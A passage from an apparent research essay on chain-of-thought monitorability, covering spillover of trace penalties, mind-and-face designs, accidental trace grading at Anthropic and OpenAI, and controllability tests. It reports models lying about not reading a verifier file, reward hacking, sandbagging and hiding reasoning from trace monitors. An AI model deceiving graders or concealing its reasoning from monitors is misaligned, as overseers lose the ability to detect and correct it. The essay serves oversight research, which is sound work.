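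The effect also seems limited to what a model can leave unwritten. The researchers say their results are compatible with earlier evidence that models do not obfuscate reasoning they have to write down to complete a task. Opening a file and copying a number takes one step, but a model that had to combine the readings of several detectors would be less able to leave them out of its trace.

Spillover may still reach tasks the penalty never covered. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hadida and others, *Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks*, whose title is its main finding. We would expect this from parametric spillover, in which a model learns a general habit of looking safe. Conditional spillover alone is a less obvious explanation, because it depends on which traces led to penalties on particular tasks.

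Reward targeting also depends on the task reward not harming the trace by itself. In the Lean and mathematics experiments, Anwar and colleagues found that traces became less informative about the outputs even when only the task was rewarded. A mind trained on such a reward could therefore write uninformative traces even if nothing in the system were penalized.

### Two sets of weights and one agent

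The causal test depends on which texts adapt to which rewards, not on the number of networks. Using separate models for the reasoning and the answer, as mind and face does, therefore does not by itself turn one decision-maker into two. The original work on mind and face does not count agents, so applying the causal test to the design extends that work.

| Arrangement | Reward for the trace | Reward for the output | Count under Algorithm 2 |
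|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Task and penalty | Task and penalty | One agent |
| Mind and face | Task and penalty | Task and penalty | One agent |
| Mind and face with reward targeting | Task | Task and penalty | One agent |
| Mind rewarded for the task, face only for appearance | Task | Penalty | Two agents |

With reward targeting, terminal arrows run from the task reward's mechanism to the decision rules of both the mind and the face. A third arrow runs from the penalty's mechanism to the face's decision rule. Algorithm 2 finds one agent because the task reward connects the mind and the face. This result may be wrong, because the algorithm also merged the human and the robot in the assistance game that Kenton and colleagues describe. Neither the algorithm's result nor the separate sets of weights can therefore establish whether the mind and the face are one agent or two.

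The test does find one change. Under ordinary training, the penalty affects both the reasoning and the answer, but with both remedies it affects only the answer, which the face writes. If the developers doubled the penalty while keeping the face's rule fixed, training would not push the mind to write anything different.

In practice, the face's rule would change during training, and the penalty could affect the mind through those changes. Suppose the face sometimes submits an honest count, which fails, to look as though it counted the island. It might then get the answer right 60% of the time after a trace that mentions the file and 90% after one that doesn't. The mind would earn an average of 0.6 for the first kind of trace and 0.9 for the second, so the task reward alone would teach it to leave the file out. The actor in the actor-critic system responds to changes in the world in the same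 indirect way, through the critic. There is no sign of this in the questions with hints, where the traces kept mentioning the hint while the reward collapsed, but longer training might have a different result.

Developers could make the reasoning model (the mind) and the answer model (the face) clearly two agents by no longer rewarding the face for success at the task. A simple program would copy the mind's conclusion into the answer, and the face would write only the explanation around it and be rewarded for how good that explanation looked. A commenter on the research note describes a commercial version in which the flagship model reasons to a conclusion and a separate model turns it into a reply that people rate highly. These models would be two agents if the ratings depended only on style, but they would again share part of their utility if raters also rewarded correct answers.

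### A candid mind and a face that looks good

In the island puzzle, the model opened verifier.py and, in the same turn, falsely wrote that it could not see the code and would solve the problem directly. It did this in most responses when the judge's penalty applied, but the researchers did not see it in runs without the penalty.

Those runs effectively guaranteed the judge's approval, so the difference suggests that the model made the claim to get that approval. The model also doesn't seem to have believed its claim, because it then submitted an answer that it could get only from the file. A passing grade doesn't necessarily mean that the judge believed the claim, because its instructions allowed a pass either when the model was not reading the file or when the judge was unsure. Where the judge did believe the claim, the output deceived it.

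A monitor that read the silent traces from ordinary training would be mistaken but not deceived, because the reward did not depend on its verdict, whereas in the Python experiments it did. The silence has no purpose if it comes from parametric spillover, and if it comes from conditional spillover, its purpose is to lead to an output that the judge will pass, which does not involve the trace monitor.

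If both remedies work, the reasoning model writes that the file gives the answer as 7, so 7 is the number to submit. The answer model submits 7 and tells the user that the largest island has seven squares. The user concludes that the system counted the squares, but a monitor that reads the trace finds that the system took the number from the file.

If we treat the mind and the face as two agents, the face misleads the user. It has read the trace, so it can't be excused by ignorance, as a trace-writer might be when an answerer secretly follows a hint. Strictly speaking, the face deceives the judge, whose penalties shaped its training. It also deceives the user if users' ratings supply the penalty, or if it has learned to seek the approval of whoever reads its output.

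Whether the mind takes part in the deception depends on its reward. If a program checks the answer, the mind earns 1 whatever the user believes, so it gains nothing from the false explanation. If the task reward is the user's approval, and the user approves only when the system appears to have counted, the mind earns 1 when the face hides the file and 0 when the face admits to it. The mind would then benefit from drafting a cover story in its trace for the face to use. Every sentence in that trace could be true, including "we should tell the user that we counted". The mind would still deceive the user through the face, because the definition requires an intended influence on the user, not a false statement by the mind.

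Abram Demski raised this possibility in comments on Kokotajlo's proposal. He described the case Kokotajlo expects as one where the reasoner plots openly and the face conceals the plot. The trace, in his words, is "trained to think thoughts which help out a deceptive face". The person he was debating expected the face to be a fairly weak model that could not scheme without help, so any scheme would have to appear in the trace. Demski replied that the face and the trace together form the schemer, and that anyone who keeps training or using them together has to treat them as one schemer.

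Their disagreement is close to the choice between modeling the system as two agents or as one. Demski's view seems right about the user, who receives the same false explanation however we divide the system. The other view is right that the division matters a great deal for the monitor, because it can keep the plan readable. A one-agent model can accommodate both points, since a single agent can deceive the user without deceiving the monitor, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it planned its explanation for leaving out Einstein.

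Demski had at first objected that training the system to deceive would defeat the purpose of leaving the trace untrained. He compared it to killing the canary before entering a coal mine, since an untrained trace, like the canary, is there to warn of danger. When the other commenter explained that the face would be a separate model and only it would get this training, Demski admitted he had overlooked the distinction. He still saw a risk if the developers later discarded the face and trained the reasoner to be honest. The reasoner might then keep some of what it had learned about helping a deceptive face, without showing it in its trace.

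Reward targeting partly answers his concern, which applies most directly when the mind shares the face's reward for looking good. If a program checks the mind's answers, the mind gets no direct benefit from helping the face conceal anything. Reward targeting helps less with advice, essays and other work that no program can check, because the task reward then usually comes from someone's opinion of the output.

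Developers could also let users see more of the reasoning. The commenter who described the commercial version suggested a third model, trained to summarise the trace accurately while leaving out dangerous or private information. In the island example, its summary would show that the 7 came from the file, so the user would no longer have only the face's explanation of how the system got its answer. But the summariser would need to be rewarded for accuracy alone, because also rewarding it when users liked the summary would give it the same incentive as the face.

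## Accidental grading of reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI

The spillover researchers put pressure on their models deliberately, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally put some pressure on reasoning traces while training models they later released. In both cases, whatever calculated the reward had access to the trace as well as the output.

### Anthropic's reward code

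Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning traces in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Some of the rewards came from preference models, which predict which response people would prefer. The trace would not affect a program that only checks a number, but a preference model might well give a higher score to a response with more agreeable reasoning.

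The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, although the April document gives no share for either. Anthropic published new estimates in August in its *Risk Report* (2026), which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*:

| Model | Episodes with exposed traces that Anthropic trained on |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
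| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The August figure for Mythos Preview may be lower than the April one because it counts only episodes that Anthropic trained on. All these figures are lower bounds. Anthropic says it previously believed it had removed almost every leak, but then found more. According to Webull, a brokerage that carries company news, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

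Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier lapses. Anthropic exposed the traces of Claude Opus 4 to oversight during training, apparently because it had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. A separate error later exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

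Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, argues that Anthropic could have found the larger error by inspecting 100 random inputs to its reward functions. If 8% of all inputs contained a trace, the chance of missing every one would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. But at 0.2%, the August report's estimate for Opus 4.6, the same inspection would find the error only 18% of the time. Redwood's other suggestion would work better for rare leaks. A program could change only the trace in each of many episodes and check whether the reward changes.

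Anthropic said in April that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one reassuring test, the model did just as well at mathematics when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so its wording there does not seem to carry hidden information. The results were less reassuring on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task undetected. Among transcripts with long traces, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview.

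According to Mowshowitz, by August Anthropic believed that the leak had made Mythos Preview's traces substantially harder to monitor, as reflected in SHADE-Arena, but saw no evidence that the traces had become less faithful. Both can be true, because SHADE-Arena tests how well a model can keep a secret when asked to, and a model can get better at that without choosing to keep secrets more often. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors, which alone could have made it better at keeping secrets.

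### OpenAI's graders

OpenAI had more at stake because it monitors reasoning traces to detect misbehaviour in its models and internal agents. Korbak, Carroll and colleagues cited the company's ongoing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier models when it began publishing tests of how well models control their traces, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. That model was later found to be one of those affected by the accidental grading.

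OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded reasoning after it built a system to detect such grading and ran it on past training runs. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that language-model graders had been able to read the reasoning traces of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training episodes.

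OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on how easy the models were to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* sets out the evidence:

- A grader that could see the trace agreed with one that could not about as often as two graders without the trace agreed when their instructions differed slightly.
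- OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly steady over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 Instant again and found no effect on its score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, various amounts of training with pressure on the trace failed to change properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments applied pressure to more samples than the training of any affected model that OpenAI had released.

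### How the monitorability score works

The score measures how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, usually from its trace. OpenAI calls it g-mean², and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* gives the formula:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity.

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of hacks and does not flag 90% of honest programs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags nothing has a sensitivity of 0, so it scores 0 even if hacks are so rare that it is nearly always right. Flagging cases at random with probability q scores q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25.

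OpenAI calculates the score on 13 evaluations of three types. In the first, OpenAI changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the model. In the second, the problems have only a few possible solutions, and the monitor identifies which steps the model took. In the third, the monitor predicts a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six such evaluations, and its monitor reads the trace and some information about the task but not the final answer.

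When an evaluation changes the prompt, researchers have to separate the effect of the change from chance. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) run each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. The effect is p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the share of runs with the change in which the behaviour appears, and p₀ is the share without it. If a model picks the hinted option in 60% of runs with the hint and 20% of runs without it, the effect is 0.4, and two-thirds (0.4/0.6) of the hinted answers in runs with the hint are attributable to the hint.

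Some questions show an effect only by chance, and selecting the questions with the largest effects favours those where chance contributed most. Guan and colleagues therefore use 60% of the runs to decide whether a question shows a real effect and calculate the score from the other 40%.

The correction mattered in an evaluation of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. Late in one training run, the prompt largely stopped making the model sandbag, and the remaining wrong answers were mostly ordinary mistakes that no monitor could have traced to the prompt. The uncorrected score therefore appeared to fall, as though the model were learning to hide its sandbagging. With the new method, too few questions show a real effect from about step 600 onwards, so OpenAI would not report a score for those steps.

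A steady score is therefore useful evidence only about behaviours that the evaluations test and that are common enough to measure. An average can also hide a large change in one evaluation. If one of 13 evaluations fell from 0.8 to 0.4 and the others stayed the same, an equally weighted average would fall by only about 0.03.

The score also doesn't measure faithfulness. Guan and colleagues point out that a monitor can still follow a long multiplication if the trace leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4.

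### An omission too rare to measure

Redwood's reviewer broadly agreed with OpenAI. Learning that OpenAI had trained on traces would have made the reviewer more worried about deploying the affected models, but the company's evidence removed about 80% of that added worry. The evidence ruled out a large, easily measured effect. The reviewer still worries that a model could stop mentioning something rare and important without changing either the graders' agreement or the monitorability score.

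In the review's example, a model mentions in 0.1% of the affected trajectories that it has misaligned goals involving power. The grader lowers the reward for those trajectories and scores the rest as it would have without the trace. During training, the model learns to stop mentioning these goals.

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the share of all trajectories with a lower reward would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵,

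or 15 in every million. (The review prints 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high.) Of a million trajectories, the grader would read the traces of 15,000 and penalise 15.

Comparing graders would probably not reveal this. The reviewer thinks two graders without access to the trace might disagree 3% of the time because their instructions differ. Access to the trace would add at most 0.1 percentage points. The monitorability score would probably not reveal it either. None of the evaluations the review discusses tests whether a model mentions such goals unprompted. One that did would need about 3,000 attempts to produce the three positive cases OpenAI requires before it reports a result.

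Penalising even 15 trajectories in a million could teach a model to leave out remarks about wanting power. Such a remark doesn't help with a spreadsheet, so the task reward doesn't favour keeping it, and even a weak penalty consistently pushes against it. Frontier training runs are also very large. The reviewer guesses that this one might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case the penalised trajectories would contain about 150 million.

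The reviewer also considers a grader whose verdict changes in 1% of the trajectories where it sees the trace, which makes the affected share 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.5 billion tokens. The reviewer argues that even this small fraction of OpenAI's training could exceed the amount used in almost any published research on how quickly such training damages traces. The comparison is less worrying for the rarer omission, where the fraction is ten times smaller. OpenAI has not published the scale of its training because it is commercially sensitive.

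OpenAI's separate experiments partly address the concern about scale, since most of them affected more samples than the accident did. The reviewer found them compelling for the properties tested. However, training might change how confident traces sound faster or slower than it changes how often they mention a misaligned goal, so the reviewer would like OpenAI to test properties closer to mentioning misaligned goals.

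The review suggests a more sensitive comparison of graders, which would average the difference between their rewards over many versions of their instructions and divide it by the usual variation in reward. This would better estimate the total pressure on the trace, but a small total could still be concentrated on one type of remark. The trace-editing test Redwood proposed for Anthropic seems better suited to detecting that. OpenAI could insert a sentence about seeking power into thousands of traces and see whether the scores fell.

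OpenAI staff told the reviewer they considered the example unlikely, but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough traces to know that there were no such remarks to suppress. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly concerning. The reviewer also thought the post would not convince anyone who assumed OpenAI had selected its evidence to look good.

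Even if the example were true, a monitor might still catch the model when it tried to do something harmful, because planning the action could require reasoning in the trace. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had such goals. Later models could also learn to leave such goals out of their reasoning, since OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones. Anthropic acknowledges a similar route. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and some of the earliest models in that chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

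### Reasoning that resembles the output

In an appendix to Redwood's piece about Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models reveal significantly less of their reasoning in their traces than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised against the trace. But he doesn't think the accidents were the main cause. He thinks the models don't strongly distinguish their thinking from their output, and sometimes do their thinking in the output, so training that improves the output probably changes the trace too. He also suspects that some of the transcripts used early in training show models reasoning about things that their traces don't mention.

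This is a version of spillover. If Greenblatt is right, fixing the reward code will do little to make the traces more revealing. We would also expect the traces of Opus 4.6, with an estimated 0.2% of episodes affected, to reveal almost as little as those of Mythos Preview, with 5.1%. Anthropic believes the leak substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, which suggests that the accidents played a larger role, at least in that model. Comparing the two models could not settle the matter because they differ in too many other ways. Training one model twice, with and without the leak, would be much more informative.

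Greenblatt's explanation also makes the two-agent model harder to apply to these systems, because spillover means developers can't change one decision rule without affecting the other. A model that reasons in its output does the trace-writer's job in the answerer's text, so the boundary between the two texts may not separate reasoning from communication.

Greenblatt's account gives us a reason to expect that the model pursues the same goals in its reasoning and its final answer, but it doesn't prove that there is only one decision-maker. Two decision-makers could write in the same style, and a model that confuses its thinking with its output may do so more on some tasks than on others.

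It also weakens the case for deception under the one-agent model, because an omission carried over from the model's output by habit may not serve to influence readers of the trace.

### Pressure without proof of deception

Both companies put training pressure on some reasoning traces. Anthropic acknowledges that the error would have supervised the reasoning to some extent. At OpenAI, the graders could see the trace, although its effect on their scores was too small to detect. Neither company has shown that this pressure produced obfuscated reasoning. The closest evidence is Anthropic's SHADE-Arena result, which comes from a test where the model had been asked to keep a secret.

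The accidents also differ from the Python experiments, in which the reward depended on a monitor that checked for hacking. A preference model or a grader of office work may reward polite or confident reasoning whether or not it reveals misbehaviour, and could even reward candour.

Redwood's example shows what would have to be true for a trace to deceive the grader. Suppose the model has a power-seeking goal and acts on it when it can, but its trace doesn't mention the goal. The grader gives the trace a normal score, as though the model had no such goal, and would have given a lower score if it had known about the goal. If the model would mention the goal when a normal score was guaranteed, then it left the goal out to get that score. Under the one-agent model, that would be deceiving the grader.

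Treating the system as two agents would not change much here. A separate agent that wrote the reasoning could not be excused as ignorant of the goal, because in the example it mentioned the goal until the penalties trained it to stop.

A company could test whether anything like this happened by training the same model with and without the trace visible to the grader, then comparing how often each version mentions things a grader might dislike. OpenAI's repeated training of GPT-5.4 Instant came closest to this, but the result Redwood describes is the general monitorability score, which may be unable to detect such a rare omission.

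## How far models can choose what their reasoning says

Redwood's example assumes that a model could mention or omit its power-seeking goal in its trace, depending on how the grader would react. Ward and colleagues' test of intention makes a similar assumption, because it compares what an agent did with something else it could have done. A trace is therefore a decision in the full sense only if the system could have written it differently for a reason. If it couldn't, the trace is a by-product of reaching the answer. It may still mislead a monitor, but not because the system intended it to.

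A model's ability to control what its reasoning says is a matter of degree. Suppose a monitor's approval is worth 1 unit of reward to a model, and the monitor never approves candid reasoning. The model can try to leave out the incriminating part, but trying lowers its task reward by 0.05 because it has to attend to its wording as well as the problem. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if it works more than 5% of the time. A model that succeeds 2% of the time does better to reason normally, while one that succeeds 60% of the time gains 0.55 on average by trying.

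Researchers estimate this ability by measuring controllability, which is how often a model follows an instruction about what its trace may contain.

### Following instructions in traces and in answers

In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities published a study of how well 13 reasoning models can control their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes their test, CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to add a given word to every sentence. In an example from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, the model had to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

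According to The Decoder, the models' scores for controlling their reasoning ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models scored below 10%. When the models had to control their final outputs instead, they scored between 37.8% and 69.3%.

OpenAI gives a lower maximum for traces, 15.4%, but only for "current" frontier models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a year old when the study came out, so OpenAI probably left it out of that range. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the 13 models and still gives 15.4% as the highest score, apparently having missed the word "current". With either maximum, the highest score for a trace was lower than the lowest score for an output.

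The models usually understood what they had to do. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, noted the slip in its trace, and then used it four more times.

Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their traces, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it. The score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. We would expect this if training shapes the trace only as a means of reaching the answer, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the trace follows an instruction about wording. Developers do train models to follow instructions in their final outputs, which probably explains much of the gap between the scores for traces and those for final outputs.

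Incentives to hide something made little difference. Telling the models that a monitor would read their traces raised the scores by at most four percentage points.

### Habit or inability?

A model can fail to follow an instruction because of a habit it could break. *The First Few Tokens Matter* finds that much of this failure happens at the very start of the reasoning trace. Without any instruction, Qwen3-32B began its reasoning with "Okay" with a probability of 99.89%. When an instruction called for something like capital letters or Spanish, the probability was still 99.40%. An ordinary "Okay" breaks the rule about capitals immediately. The instructions made compliant openings more likely, but the combined probability of those openings was still below 0.25% on average.

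When the researchers blocked the usual opening words, average compliance rose from 7.8% to 25.4% for Qwen3-32B and from 2.9% to 22.5% for a similar OLMo model. Adding an example of a compliant trace to the prompt raised it further, to 49.0% and 37.4%. These models evidently had more control over their traces than their ordinary scores indicated. The paper also cites Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh (2026), who found that a small amount of fine-tuning increased controllability. So even if the trace is a by-product in one version of a model, it may not be in the next.

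The average score also combines different abilities. Some instructions require the model to add something to its trace, such as a number before each sentence, while others require it to change its style or leave something out. Across twelve models, those that did well on one of the adding or style tasks tended to do well on the rest, with an average correlation of 0.61. Scores on the two tasks that required leaving something out were also correlated, at 0.74. But the average correlation between the two groups of tasks was −0.29, so models that were good at adding or restyling were, if anything, slightly worse at leaving things out.

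To keep a hint or a goal out of its trace, a model must be able to leave things out. Models better at this were often harder to monitor, although the result varied between evaluations. Models better at adding and restyling were more often easier to monitor. A high average score could therefore come from abilities that pose little threat to monitoring. The researchers recommend reporting the categories separately, which seems right. However, their evidence is weakest on leaving things out, the most important ability, because they had only two tasks for it.

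### GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, control over traces had increased sharply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports its own results on CoT-Control along with tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI):

| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance in traces of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Compliance across all samples (AISI) | not given | 48% | 93% |
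| Length of mathematics problems solved without a trace (AISI) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI compares traces of similar length because long traces are harder to control. Earlier figures are therefore not directly comparable. For example, The Decoder reports a score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but at a length of 10,000 characters, probably about twice that of the traces in the table. AISI's higher scores may come partly from shorter traces, since it also found that control falls considerably over longer reasoning.

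Comparing traces of equal length can introduce another bias. Astra tends to write less than Sol, so a 1,000-token trace from Astra may come from a harder question than a 1,000-token trace from Sol. The March study found that harder tasks lower compliance, so the first row of the table may understate how much control improved.

OpenAI ran only the question-answering parts of the test, but says results on those parts correlate closely with results on the full test. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction, so it doesn't come only from style.

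In one example, the models had to alternate between capital and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 Thinking spent much of its trace discussing the instruction and then failed to follow it. GPT-5.6 Sol switched mostly to symbols but also did not follow the instruction. Astra followed it from the first word and wrote a complete calculation. All three chose the right answer.

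### Working without a trace

In another example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. It could do this because it didn't need its trace to find the answer. A model with good control can fill its trace with something else, but it can solve a hard problem that way only if it can also do without written working.

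The last row of the table measures this second ability as the length, in minutes, of competition problems that a model solves about half the time when it has to answer immediately. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems during training, but the increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is so large that some of it would remain even if Astra's figure were much too high.

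OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, investigates what increases each ability and finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can both increase control over traces. The March study found that reinforcement learning had the opposite effect, but in a small model trained only on mathematics. Frontier models are trained on many more kinds of task, some of which may reward close attention to instructions. That attention could then spill over from the output into the trace.

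Changes in a model's architecture can improve reasoning without a trace, and so can lower perplexity before any further training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. Since the main purpose of the first stage of training is to predict text better, developers can't easily avoid this cause of declining monitorability.

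draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity do more without written reasoning. The correlation is strong, but other things tend to improve along with perplexity, so it can't establish the cause by itself. draganover also cites a report in The Information that Astra is a "looped" transformer. Such a model passes text through the same layers several times before it writes each token. Looping gets information back to earlier layers without writing it down, which removes some of the need for a trace.

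Developers can sometimes choose more visible reasoning, but it takes more computation. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long trace can match a stronger one with a short trace. The small model is easier to monitor.

Astra still needs a trace for some problems. OpenAI selected mathematics problems that took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to work on them secretly during a software task. A monitor that could see everything the model did always detected the mathematics. Its job was fairly easy, because it was looking only for irrelevant mathematics, but this is still reasonable evidence that Astra can't hide long reasoning that it has to write down. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when a model needs a trace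 to reach its answer, the trace may not reveal to a monitor what influenced that answer.

### From following instructions to evading monitors

OpenAI also tested concealment directly. When the prompt told Astra and Sol to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both reduced their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the prompt also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the traces caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades trace monitors even better in some tests.

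In these tests, the model had instructions to hide something. One experiment comes closer to testing whether it would do so for a reason of its own. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy storage system, and a monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks.

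Here, Astra's trace changed because of what Astra had learned about its reader, as we would expect if the model were choosing what to write in it. There are reasons for caution, though. The message specified that the monitor could see the reasoning but not the actions, and a model already playing an attacker might well take that as a hint to keep quiet in its reasoning. A similar message had no clear effect in the multiple-choice test, where Astra hid its deliberate failures only when the prompt told it to. And a monitor that could also see the actions caught every attack on the decoy.

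In the November study, OpenAI warns that controllability and the ability to work without a reasoning trace are both imperfect proxies for monitorability. One reason, Inc. Russia reports, is that models with more control over their traces were no more successful at evading monitors in separate tests. OpenAI still concludes that the two proxies together indicate that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

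The evidence is mixed on whether controllability predicts how well a model can hide its reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* cites a study by Haskins and others (2026) in which controllability predicted how much models obscured their reasoning after learning about monitoring from documents. Some tasks, including those that changed only the case of letters, had no predictive value. Astra has more control over its reasoning than Sol and evades trace monitors better, but the two models differ in many other ways. A controllability score seems more useful as a reason to test a model's concealment directly than as an estimate of that ability.

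### Ability and intention

The low March scores support treating a trace as a by-product. If GPT-5.5 Thinking can make its trace follow an instruction only 1.7% of the time, a hint missing from the trace is more likely to be an accident of how the model reasons than a deliberate omission. In the invented example, where trying to hide something carries a penalty of 0.05, a model with that success rate would do better not to try. Trying would be worthwhile at Sol's 16.1% or Astra's 60.9%. These rates measure how often models obey harmless instructions, so they only roughly indicate how often an attempt to mislead would work.

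The scores also describe a trained model with fixed weights. Training can make a trace misleading, as it did in the Python experiments, even if the model could never write a misleading trace on request. If we treat the model and its training together as the agent, the alternatives are all the traces that different rewards would have produced. OpenAI says that low controllability doesn't guarantee high monitorability, because direct training pressure can still reduce monitorability.

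Higher controllability makes it possible for the trained model itself to misreport intentionally, but doesn't show that it does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its evidence of evasion by Astra comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

Astra's traces are less informative than Sol's even when nobody asks it to hide anything, but the main reason seems to be that they are shorter. When Astra writes more, a monitor can mostly predict its behaviour about as well as Sol's, although a few evaluations showed a smaller gap even in long traces. It therefore seems more likely that Astra needs less written working than that it is choosing what to conceal.

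A model may also be able to make its reasoning less revealing but not more. OpenAI gave Astra programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, and asked it to make its reasoning either more or less monitorable. The monitor caught less of the cheating when Astra was trying to be less monitorable, but Astra seemed unable to make its traces more revealing than usual. The test of intention compares a misleading trace with a candid one, so if Astra can't write a more candid trace, its ordinary omissions are not choices, even if it hides things well on request. However, its ordinary traces may already have revealed most of what the monitor could use, leaving little room for improvement.
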